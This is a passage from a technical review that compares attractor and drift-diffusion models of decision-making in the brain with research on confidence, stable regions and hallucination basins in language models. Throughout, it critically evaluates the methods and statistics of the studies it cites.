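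The two accounts differ in how evidence before the choice affects it. Suppose there is no noise, a pulse moves x from 0 to 0.3, and one unit of time later a second pulse moves it back by 0.3. In a drift-diffusion model, x returns to 0. In the double well with I = 0, x grows to about 0.65 between the pulses, so the second pulse lowers it only to about 0.35, and x then goes on to 1. *Neural circuit dynamics underlying accumulation* reports that a brief pulse of motion affects LIP neurons less when it comes later, and interprets this as support for an attractor network.

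In both models, the final state may not show how strong the evidence was. A drift-diffusion process always stops at the same value, whether it got there quickly on strong evidence or slowly on weak evidence, so only the time taken reflects the difference. Wang argues that an attractor network has two other advantages: it maintains its choice without a separate memory mechanism, and it does not require neurons that integrate evidence without loss. The models can be hard to tell apart in practice, because with weaker feedback Wong and Wang's network behaves roughly like drift-diffusion.

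### Discrete states in mouse frontal cortex

Inagaki and colleagues (2019) studied neurons in the mouse frontal cortex that keep firing during a delay before the animal acts. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) illustrates two possible explanations for this firing by comparing the level of activity to the position of a ball. On flat ground, the ball stays wherever it is placed, so activity could persist at any level. If there are two valleys, the ball ends up in one of them, so activity could persist at only two levels.

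Evidence from inside the cells suggests that the cause lies in the connections between neurons rather than within individual ones. When Inagaki and colleagues recorded from inside cells and injected current, they found no slowing of the cells' own dynamics and no change in the number of spike bursts during the delay. They also used light to disturb the activity briefly. The activity usually returned to the end point it had been approaching, but sometimes it switched to the other one, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. This is strong evidence for two attractors while the animal holds a plan, but it does not establish that the plan formed in a single jump.

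### Steps or ramps in LIP

The average firing rate of LIP neurons ramps up or down as a monkey decides, but averaging across trials can hide sudden changes. If a neuron jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at a different moment on each trial, its average rises smoothly. *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) therefore fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 LIP neurons. In one, the firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound, and in the other it jumped once, from an undecided rate to a high or low one. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better, and the direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than spike counts did.

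In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argue that the comparison was unfair because the stepping model allowed a change at any time, while the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. The monkey may have used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of a stimulus that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and a short ramp at an unpredictable time can look like a step. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each of which supported one option to a different degree. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts after each shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect because more neurons would already have jumped, but their effect did not shrink.

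Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that these points did not change their finding that stepping described most of the neurons better. *Cause for pause* (2016) challenged the finding again, arguing that a ramping model with a lower limit on firing rates would explain about half of the neurons better. The later paper *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* used more realistic models of spiking and again found more stepping neurons than ramping ones, but, as its title indicates, it gives both patterns a role.

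Recordings from single neurons cannot settle whether the population ramps or steps, because a population can ramp even if every neuron in it steps, as long as they step at different times. Latimer and colleagues acknowledged this in their original paper. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* recorded many LIP neurons at once and found that their combined activity on single trials followed the decision variable of the drift-diffusion model. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field* likewise found smooth transitions through many states in another region that controls eye movements. So the evidence favours a graded decision variable in the population, at least while the decision is forming. That does not rule out attractors, since Wang's network also ramps before it settles.

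### A sudden change at commitment

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for the moment when accumulation ends. Twelve rats heard clicks from the left and right and earned water by turning to the side with more clicks. The team recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum, often from hundreds of neurons at once. Because the clicks came at random times, the researchers could separate changes in neural activity driven by a click from changes the brain produced between clicks. In the double-well equation, I is the input-driven part and x − x³ is the self-generated, or autonomous, part.

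At first, clicks drove most of the change in neural activity. Later, autonomous dynamics drove most of it, and activity moved in a largely different direction. Luo and colleagues found that this flexible description fitted the recordings better than a model restricted to three earlier hypotheses, including drift-diffusion along a line and a network with two attractors. In all three hypotheses, autonomous dynamics matter from the start, but in the rats these dynamics were weak until late in the decision.

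To time the change on single trials, the team used a simpler model in which evidence accumulates to a bound and neurons then switch to a different way of representing the choice. The model identified a commitment time on 34.7% of trials, and these times varied widely and could precede the rat's movement by a second or more. Clicks influenced the rat's choice until the inferred commitment time, when their influence fell abruptly to zero. Rats were less accurate on trials without an identifiable commitment time. The model also accounts for both ramps and steps, because neurons equally involved before and after commitment appear to ramp, while those involved mainly afterwards appear to step.

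Luo and colleagues looked for the point of commitment, after which new evidence no longer mattered. This is a stricter sense of commitment than the one used above for language models, where a model's leading answer may stop changing while new evidence could still overturn it. The results suggest that a decision can build up gradually and still end abruptly. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* describes a similar sequence in premotor and motor cortex, where activity shifts with the evidence during deliberation and moves into a roughly perpendicular set of states at commitment.

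### How to recognise an attractor

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) credits attractor models with explaining how the brain sustains activity and corrects errors. But neither ability is enough to identify an attractor. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) notes that a chain of stages, each feeding only the next, can also hold a signal for as many steps as it has stages. In that paper's analysis of rat recordings, activity became more persistent after commitment, but the analysis did not show that the activity settled at a fixed point.

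The double well suggests four tests that apply to any system, each of which has a possible false positive.

| Test | Result in the double well | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Start from different states | With I = 0, starts at 0.1 and 2 both end at 1 | A constant input that drives every start to the same state |
| Give a small push | A push from 1 to 0.4 fades, and x returns to 1 | A push in a direction that the system ignores |
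| Give larger pushes | A push from 1 to 0.05 fades, but one to −0.05 sends x to −1 | An all-or-none output that hides a graded state |
| Apply the same input after different histories | With I = −0.2, x stays at 0.88 if it started at 1, but goes to −1.09 if it started at 0 | An accumulator that stores past evidence without any valleys |

Dependence on history and recovery from small pushes are each weak evidence of competing attractors on their own. An accumulator without separate stable states depends on its history, but it keeps the effect of a small push. A system with a single stable state recovers from pushes of any size, so it has no threshold beyond which it moves to a different answer. To identify two competing attractors, researchers need to show that the same system, under the same input, recovers from small pushes and moves to the other answer when a push exceeds a threshold.

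## Graded confidence from an all-or-none choice

An attractor network can end in the same state whether the evidence was strong or weak. Confidence can still be graded if it comes from something other than that final state. Statistical decision confidence, an account from neuroscience, derives both the choice and the confidence from one graded quantity, the decision variable. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is correct, given the internal evidence behind the choice.

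### One number for choice and confidence

In the simplest version, positive evidence favours one answer and negative evidence the other, but the decision-maker has access only to a noisy version of it:

d = evidence + noise

The sign of d determines the choice, and its size, |d|, determines the confidence.

Suppose the evidence is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density of a particular d is proportional to exp(−(d − 1)²/2) if the evidence is +1, and to exp(−(d + 1)²/2) if it is −1. The first divided by the second is exp(2d), so the odds that the sign of d is right are exp(2|d|) to 1. As a probability, this is:

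P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|d|))

Confidence is therefore 0.55 when |d| is 0.1, 0.73 when it is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 1.5. The softmax function gives the same curve for two options, so the model's token probabilities would be calibrated if the logit difference between "yes" and "no" equalled 2d.

Hangya and colleagues prove that confidence defined this way always equals accuracy. Every internal state that gives a confidence of 0.8 has, by definition, an 80% chance of leading to a right answer, so any mixture of these states does too. The proof makes no assumptions about the noise or about how the system chooses. But the system can compute this confidence only with information about how noisy its evidence is and how common each kind of evidence is.

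### Keeping only the choice

In the example, the sign of d is right 84% of the time. If the system keeps only the sign, it can't distinguish a choice based on d = 0.1 from one based on d = 1.5, so its best report is 0.84 every time. This report is calibrated, as any constant report of average accuracy is, but it doesn't discriminate between choices that are more and less likely to be right.

If the system also records whether |d| is greater than 1, it has only four internal states, two for each answer. Answers with |d| above 1 are right 96% of the time, and the others are right 72% of the time. The table compares the three cases.

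| What the system keeps | Confidence it reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of d | 0.84 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.133 |
| The sign, and whether the size exceeds 1 | 0.72 or 0.96 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.119 |
| The exact value of d | Any value from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.112 |

Losing the size of d therefore reduces discrimination but leaves calibration intact. A single extra yes-or-no distinction recovers about three quarters of the lost discrimination, so a system with discrete states can still have useful confidence if it has more states than answers. People may also have discrete levels of confidence. *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete* (Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo, 2016) compared models of how nine people made pairs of linked decisions. A model with two or three levels of confidence predicted their behaviour better than a Bayesian model, although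 the sample was small.

### The folded X

Statistical decision confidence also predicts that as the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises for right answers and falls for wrong ones, a pattern called the folded X. With the same noise as before, raising the strength of the evidence from 0 to 1 and then to 2 increases the average |d| of right answers from 0.80 to 1.29 and then to 2.06. For wrong answers, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.53 and then to 0.37, because strong positive evidence rarely produces a negative d, and when it does, d is usually just below zero.

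Hangya and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for many kinds of noise, under two assumptions. The rule for converting d into confidence must be the same on easy and hard trials, and high-confidence states must become steadily more common among right answers and rarer among wrong ones as the evidence gets stronger. The first assumption can fail if an experimenter presents all the hard trials together, because the decision-maker can learn that they are hard and adjust the rule.

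Calibrated confidence can look miscalibrated when researchers sort answers by a measure of difficulty that the decision-maker can't see. For example, if evidence strengths are spread evenly over a wide range and the noise is symmetric, average confidence on trials with no evidence either way is 0.75, although only half of those answers are right. This looks like overconfidence, but the decision-maker doesn't know which trials these are, and across the whole experiment, answers given with a confidence of 0.75 are right 75% of the time.

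### Confidence from competing pools of neurons

Wei and Wang show how an attractor network can produce graded confidence. They simulated a version of the moving-dots task in which monkeys could, on some trials, choose a small but certain reward instead of reporting the direction. In the network, this sure option activates a third pool of neurons, which competes with the pools for the two directions. If one direction pool is much more active than the other, it suppresses the third pool, but if their activity is similar, the sure option usually wins.

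Wei and Wang define confidence as the probability that the network turns down the sure option, and fit it as an S-shaped function of the difference in firing rate between the two direction pools. On this curve, confidence is about 0.1 when the pools fire equally, 0.5 when they differ by 25 spikes per second and 0.9 when they differ by 50. The network took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief. It was also more accurate on trials where it turned the option down than on trials without the option, so this confidence carried information about correctness.

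Confidence reflects how strongly the network's choice resists a competing input, and no part of the network computes a probability. This resistance changes as the network settles. When Wei and Wang offered the sure option later in the delay, the network chose it less often, but its accuracy hardly changed. Confidence therefore rose without new evidence, so the calibration of a system that settles depends on when its confidence is read.

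*Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task* questions whether the task measures confidence. Its network reproduces behaviour and neural recordings by treating the task as a choice among three options, with no separate assessment of the decision. The monkeys may therefore not be judging their own choices, but the graded difference between the pools still predicts what they do.

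### Judging a choice to be wrong

In these worked examples, confidence never falls below 0.5. The system chooses whichever answer d favours, so the same d cannot indicate that the other answer is more likely. Yet people often realise they have made a mistake as soon as they respond. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) explain the difference by distinguishing first-order confidence, which uses the same internal signal as the choice, from second-order confidence, which uses a separate but related signal.

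A second-order system assesses its own choice much as it would assess someone else's. Suppose it receives two signals about the same evidence, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first signal is negative, so the system chooses "left". The second is +1.5, which favours "right" by odds of 20 to 1. But the choice is also evidence. Choices based on the first signal are right 84% of the time, so this one favours "left" by 5.3 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 3.8 to 1 for "right", so the system's confidence in its choice should be 0.21. If the second signal were 0, its confidence would be 0.84, the usual accuracy of its choices.

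Evidence that arrives after the choice can also push confidence below 0.5, and Fleming and Daw treat this as a special case of their second-order model. The ability to detect errors disappears as the two signals become identical. The second-order model also predicts that making a choice should help people judge it. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which people distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rated their confidence after deciding rather than before.

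For a question with two possible answers, the token probability of the more likely answer can't fall below 0.5 either, so it is a first-order measure. Stated confidence comes from a later computation that may use other information. The folded X doesn't distinguish these two kinds of confidence, because Fleming and Daw obtained it from both models.

### Testing the logit difference

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether the difference between two answers' logits, which they call LD, behaves like the decision variable d. LD might predict correctness without doing so, for example if it mixed relevant evidence with irrelevant features of the question. They looked for four signatures:

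1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. LD rises with the evidence for one answer and falls with the evidence for the other.
3. Among trials with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger |LD| are more often right.
4. |LD| follows the folded X.

The first two signatures show only that LD reflects the evidence. The other two concern how LD varies when the evidence is equally strong and how it differs between right and wrong answers.

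The study used four models that accept images. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, while Gemini Flash 3 reasoned first. In the visual tasks, the models judged which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. In a memory task, they judged which of two cities had the larger population. LD reaches an extreme value once Gemini states an answer in its reasoning, so the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and then asked for an answer.

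The table shows selected results. The coefficient comes from a regression that predicts correctness from |LD| while holding the strength of the evidence roughly fixed. A positive coefficient means a larger |LD| goes with higher accuracy. The slopes show how |LD| changes as the evidence gets stronger. Only the signs of the slopes can be compared between rows, because the tasks use different units and the models' logits have different ranges.

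| Model | Task | Coefficient | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Contrast | 4.12 | 8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Size | 1.46 | 7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | 0.55 | 48.74 | About 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | 0.29 | 58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | 0.70 | 58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Shape | 0.21 | 150.94 | −34.55 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | 0.34 | 13.84 | −19.10 |
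| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Cities | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Cities | 0.12 | 0.68 | −0.59 |

In the visual and memory tasks, the only exception to the folded X was Gemma 3 on contrast, where |LD| stayed flat on wrong answers. The researchers excluded Gemma 4's results on the size task because the model was right only 51% of the time. In Qwen's contrast judgements, |LD| separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the actual difference in contrast. The logits therefore contained information about individual answers beyond the images' intended difficulty.

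The city task shows that a model can pass these tests even when its confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Qwen was right on 62% of the pairs and Gemma 3 on 61%. Both showed the folded X, but the AUROC of |LD| was only 0.59 for each. The signatures reflect how the signal is organised and provide little evidence of how well it predicts correctness.

### Different images in place of neural noise

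A brain responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus, which makes d noisy. The models in this study always produce the same logits for the same input, so Kumaran and colleagues varied details of the image while keeping the nominal strength of the evidence constant. They generated new noise patches with the same difference in contrast, moved the circles by up to six pixels and changed the size of the shapes by up to 6%. They compare this to experiments with moving dots, where each trial uses a new random set of dots.

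The substitution can test whether LD carries information beyond nominal difficulty, but it doesn't reproduce neural noise. A person who misjudges an image may get it right the next time, whereas these models would repeat the error. Some images may also be harder for the model than others with the same nominal strength. A low |LD| would then indicate a difficulty that the experimenters hadn't measured. |LD| would still be a useful measure of confidence, even though nothing inside the model varied at random.

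A constant bias towards one answer could also produce the last two signatures, even without noise. In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering "below", and chose the two answers equally often only when the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger, a difference of 0.08 on the study's scale. Suppose LD were exactly the size difference minus 0.08. If the lower circle were larger by 0.02, LD would be −0.06 and the answer would be wrong. At 0.06, LD would be −0.02, which is closer to zero but still wrong. If the upper circle were larger by the same amounts, LD would be −0.10 and −0.14, and both answers would be right. |LD| would therefore fall with strength for wrong answers, rise with strength for right ones, and be larger for right answers at each strength.

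Bias is unlikely to explain all the results. Qwen's bias in the contrast task was only about 0.02, on a scale that ran to 0.40. When the researchers redefined the correct answer in Gemma 3's size judgements relative to the model's own balance point, accuracy still rose with |LD|. In the shape task, they placed the boundary between "angular" and "round" where each model's own answers were evenly split, so "correct" there means consistent with the model's usual boundary.

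### Doubts about the folded X

A system with optimal confidence need not show the folded X. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver trying to make out a traffic light in heavy rain. The colour the driver sees may be misleading, but the driver can also see the rain and so can tell that the colour is hard to judge. Confidence should be low in heavy rain, whatever colour the driver sees, and higher in clear weather. In their simulations, when the decision-maker could tell how difficult each trial was, optimal confidence rose as trials became easier, for both right and wrong answers. They list six studies of people that do not fit the folded X, three of which also found that confidence rose for both.

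A folded X does not show that confidence is Bayesian either, because other ways of computing confidence also produce it. Hangya and colleagues found it when they used 1 minus the p-value of a t-test as the confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compares seven rules for computing confidence from a network's output, some Bayesian and some not, and all of them produced the pattern. *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016) tested people on perception and general knowledge, including which of two countries had more inhabitants, and found that their confidence followed the folded X. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* argues that the experiment could not establish whether that confidence was Bayesian.

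Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their study. Any quantity that rises steadily with |d| can pass their tests, whether it is a probability or the raw strength of the evidence. The difference matters when the reliability of the evidence changes. In the earlier example, |d| = 1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 2, the same |d| should correspond to a confidence of only 0.62. A system that reads confidence from |d| alone would report 0.88 in both cases and be overconfident in the second.

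People may also base their confidence on raw evidence. Xue (2024) reports three experiments in which raw evidence fitted people's confidence better than a Bayesian calculation did. A language model's confidence, if based on raw evidence, could still discriminate well among questions of one kind, but it would need recalibrating whenever the reliability of the evidence changed. Kumaran and colleagues successfully calibrated |LD| on new trials of the same tasks by dividing it by a fitted temperature. This does not show that the same temperature would work for a different kind of question.

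### Complex visual reasoning

The full pattern disappeared when the task required reasoning about a scene. Kumaran and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and blurred the images to vary the difficulty. Qwen and Gemini judged whether two groups had equally many objects, or whether a particular kind of object was present. The slopes in the table show how |LD| changed as the images became clearer.

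| Model and question | AUROC from blur alone | AUROC from blur and LD | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 0.666 | 0.726 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 0.632 | 0.703 | 1.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, object present | 0.774 | 0.825 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| Gemini, object present | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

|LD| still added information about correctness beyond the amount of blur. But on wrong answers it stayed roughly flat, apart from a small rise for Qwen when comparing numbers of objects. Qwen's strong preference for "yes" also restricts its results, because the researchers analysed only questions whose right answer was "yes". All of Qwen's errors in the table are therefore cases in which it wrongly answered "no".

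Kumaran and colleagues argue that these results don't count against statistical decision confidence. Blur doesn't favour either answer, as a difference in contrast does, and nobody knows how it affects the model's decision variable, so the theory makes no definite prediction about the folded X. This defence is reasonable, but it means the experiment couldn't have refuted the theory. Rausch and Zehetleitner's argument suggests another explanation. Blur is visible, like the rain on the traffic light, so a model that took it into account should be less confident on blurred images whether its answer was right or wrong.

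### Withholding doubtful answers

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's later behaviour followed LD. After each contrast judgement, they showed the model the image and its answer again and asked it whether to give the answer to the user or abstain. The prompt told it to abstain if it estimated that the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. They chose this threshold because Qwen gave nearly every answer under more permissive prompts and withheld nearly every answer under stricter ones.

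Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers. |LD| predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the difference in contrast. On 91.6% of trials, Qwen's decision matched a rule of abstaining whenever |LD| was low. Two unrelated policies with the same abstention rate would agree on about 78% of trials. The experiment didn't manipulate LD, so this correlation alone doesn't establish that LD caused the abstentions.

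The answers that Qwen withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the prompt. It avoided almost every error but withheld 87% of its correct answers. Its abstentions followed the graded signal closely, but it applied a much stricter threshold than the prompt specified.

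## Do transformers settle into discrete states?

An attractor requires a process that acts on a state repeatedly, so that small perturbations can fade. In a transformer, that process could be either the sequence of layers within a single pass or the sequence of passes that generate one token after another.

### Layers and tokens

A pass through the layers is feedforward, meaning that information moves from each layer to the next and never back. Such a stack can still behave like an attractor network. Suppose each of eight layers applies one step of the double well, with no evidence for either side:

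x after the layer = x + 0.5 × (x − x³)

A state that starts at 0.1 leaves the eighth layer at 0.998, and one that starts at −0.1 leaves it at −0.998. If a push moves x from 1 to 0.4, four more layers bring it back to 0.99. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* notes that feedforward networks can correct errors this way, but that only a recurrent network can sustain activity indefinitely after its input ends.

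In a real transformer, each layer has its own weights, so researchers have no single update rule whose stable points they could calculate. They can instead run the model twice on the same text, change the hidden state at an early layer in one run, and check whether the hidden states of the two runs get closer at later layers.

The model applies the same weights at every token, so processing across tokens is more like a network evolving over time. But the hidden states at earlier positions are computed from the text, so the same text always produces the same states. The hysteresis test requires two different states after identical text, which an unmodified model can't have. If two runs end in different states, their inputs also differed, so only an intervention on the hidden states can separate the effect of the state from the effect of the input.

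### Stable regions between layers

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the hidden states of two prompts, A and B, at the last token after the first layer. They ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. In one pair, a sentence about a house ended in "was very" or "was in". As α rose, the final state barely moved at first, then jumped, then levelled off. They call the flat stretches stable regions.

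For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and another in "a cloud of dust", the distance rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in the same region. But they divided each curve by its value at α = 1, so the curves don't show how large the total change was. A straight line could mean a small change within a region, or that there is no region. Either way, the small differences between A and B affect the output gradually.

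Models with random weights also gave nearly straight lines. The jump became sharper with training, so models learn the regions. It was also sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

Small pushes therefore have little effect and larger ones cross a threshold, as in an attractor network, but a sharp function of the input would produce the same pattern. Suppose the eight layers in the example left x unchanged and a final step computed tanh(25x), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A start at 0.1 would come out at 0.987, almost the same as before. A plot of output against input can't show whether the state recovered across the layers or stayed displaced until a steep final step.

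### Which pushes matter

In a later paper, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the direction of a push matters as well as its size. They rotated the hidden state at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the state near the end of the network had changed by a set amount. Some directions represented a concept, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others were random.

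They then combined two directions. If a push of size a₁ is enough along the first direction alone, and b₁ along the second alone, their model says that a push with components a and b reaches the threshold when:

(a / a₁)ᵖ + (b / b₁)ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after scaling for the model's sensitivity to each direction. When p is above 2, the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Across six models, p averaged about 2.3 for concept directions and was close to 2 for random directions. At p = 2.4, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions has to be about 6% larger than a push along either one alone to reach the threshold.

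The experiment tests a theory about how a model could compute with more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions. The concepts then interfere, so the model has to suppress the interference without suppressing the concepts. The results fit the theory, but the difference is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they can't settle the question without knowing the model's true features. They measured when a push starts to matter rather than whether the model undoes it.

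### Do disturbed states return?

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, came closer to testing for a return. In versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they rotated a hidden state through a full circle, passed every point on the circle through a block of layers, and measured how fast the output changed with the angle. The output changed slowly near states taken from real text, and fastest at about 90 degrees to either side.

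Pairs of states from real text usually had a region of fast change between them, while pairs of artificial states with similar statistics usually did not. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. The researchers describe the slow regions as attracting basins that keep different states apart.

But "slow" here means slow compared with the rest of the circle. If a block of layers doubled small differences near a real state and multiplied them by five elsewhere, the plot would show a basin even though the differences grew everywhere. A state is an attractor only if small differences around it shrink.

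Better evidence comes from what happened to the artificial states over many layers. At first, many shrank in length as they passed through a block, whereas states from real text usually grew. After more layers, the artificial states grew at close to the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the model moves unnatural states into more natural regions. This resembles the recovery of an attractor network, but it shows a return to the normal range rather than to the particular state that existed before a push. A model could bring a disturbed state back into the normal range and still produce a different answer.

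The researchers also used the basins to improve steering Llama from English to Chinese. They adjusted the strength for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. Compared with the best fixed strength from earlier tuning, this lowered the share of clearly non-Chinese tokens on general web text from 8.2% to 6.6% and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. The geometry therefore predicts something about behaviour. However, a sharp function with flat regions would lead to the same choice of strength, because a state in the middle of a flat region is far from any boundary.

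### Basins of hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose that hallucinations occur when a hidden state falls into a region from which later layers can't recover information about the prompt. They place the centre of this region at the average hidden state for uninformative prompts, such as "Hello". If each layer multiplies the hidden state's distance from the centre by at most α, where α is below 1, then n layers multiply it by at most αⁿ. With α = 0.9, ten layers would reduce the distance to at most 35% of the original.

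That result holds only if the layers contract around the centre, which the main experiments don't test. They measure how well the distance from average hidden states separates true answers from hallucinated ones. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for four of the models.

| Model | Factual questions (HaluEval) | Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
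| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | Not tested | 0.944 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | Not tested | 0.939 |

Cherukuri and Varshney expected clear separation for questions with a single right answer and overlap for common misconceptions, where a model may have memorised the wrong answer. The small models fit this prediction, but the pattern reverses in the two larger ones. The smallest Llama's perfect score comes from its first layer, where a state has had little time to settle, so the score probably reflects differences in wording between the true and false answers.

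They also moved the hidden states of true answers towards the average hallucinated state and reported a higher probability of hallucination. They estimated this probability with a classifier trained on both groups of states. Such a classifier will normally score a state higher as it moves closer to the hallucinated average, whether or not the model's own layers pull states there.

### Conflicting memories with no sign of doubt

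In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to associate 1,600 invented entities with five-digit codes, using small additions to its weights. This let them control exactly what the model had learned about each entity. They then gave it prompts that stated a different code for a memorised entity. When the training had used many different phrasings, the model produced the memorised first digit about 77% of the time, but its accuracy on the memorised code fell to near chance by the fifth digit.

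The entropy of the model's digit predictions stayed flat throughout. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero if one digit has all the probability and highest if all ten are equally likely. A conflict between two sources of information therefore need not make the output look uncertain. Liang and colleagues explain this as competition between basins. The double well behaves this way, since x ends near 1 or −1 even when something pulls it both ways. But the falling accuracy could also come from how the model generates the code. Once the model writes a wrong digit, that digit becomes part of its input, and the model may confidently continue a code that matches neither source.

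The study measures basins by the distance between the model's final hidden state and the nearest average state for a memorised entity. This distance separated correct recall from made-up codes for unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. That result doesn't require attractors, because the averages come from prompts about the memorised entities, and new prompts about the same entities should land near them. In the conflict condition, where basins would compete, the AUROC was below 0.75. The researchers say their account predicts this, because the conflict unfolds over several tokens and they measured only the first. Testing that explanation would require tracking the hidden states across tokens.

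They also argue that feed-forward networks create the basins, because these networks have by far the largest local "contractive magnitude". But they calculate this magnitude by squaring a quantity that is negative where a component shrinks differences and positive where it stretches them, so a large value could mean either shrinking or stretching.

### True and false answers to the same prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for attractors across generated tokens. Akarlar sampled a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times on each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were true and at least two were false. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes named Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon, the former capital.

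Akarlar compared the model's next-token predictions in true and false runs. The predictions were identical before the first token and usually very different after it, which Akarlar interprets as sudden commitment to one of two basins. But the first predictions had to be identical because both runs have the same prompt. After that, the runs contain different tokens, and any competent language model makes different predictions after "Yangon" than after "Naypyidaw". The choice between the answers came from random sampling, and the comparison doesn't show that the hidden state was drawn towards either one.

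The main evidence comes from activation patching. After the first generated token, Akarlar replaced the hidden state at one layer of a true run with the one from a false run, or the reverse, and let the model continue writing. Each result comes from 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

| Patch | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| False state into a true run ("corruption") | 87.5% became false | 68.5% |
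| True state into a false run ("correction") | 33.3% became true | 16.0% |

The study concludes that false answers form a deep basin, which is easy to enter and hard to leave. It compares the rates of correction (false to true) and corruption (true to false) with the same 10.4% baseline, which is how often the model gave a true answer when it started again without a patch. That baseline is reasonable for correction, but corruption should be compared with how often a true run turns false without a patch, or with a patch from another true run.

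The study's other results suggest that this baseline is high. Across the 27 prompts, 55% of the original samples were false and 32% were true. One patching experiment also included an accidental control, because it varied the time of the patch from step 0 to step 4. At step 0 the true and false runs have identical hidden states, so the patch changes nothing. The corruption rate was still between 58% and 67% at every step. If a patch that changes nothing "corrupts" about six runs in ten, an average of 68.5% is weak evidence that the other patches had much effect.

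The best layers aren't meaningful either. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, rates measured over 24 trials per layer would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 9.1. The highest of 28 layers should then be about two standard deviations above the average, or 87.5%. The same calculation for correction predicts a highest rate of about 31%, close to the observed 33.3%. Layer 20 had a corruption rate of 87.5% in one experiment and about 58% in another with the same settings. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

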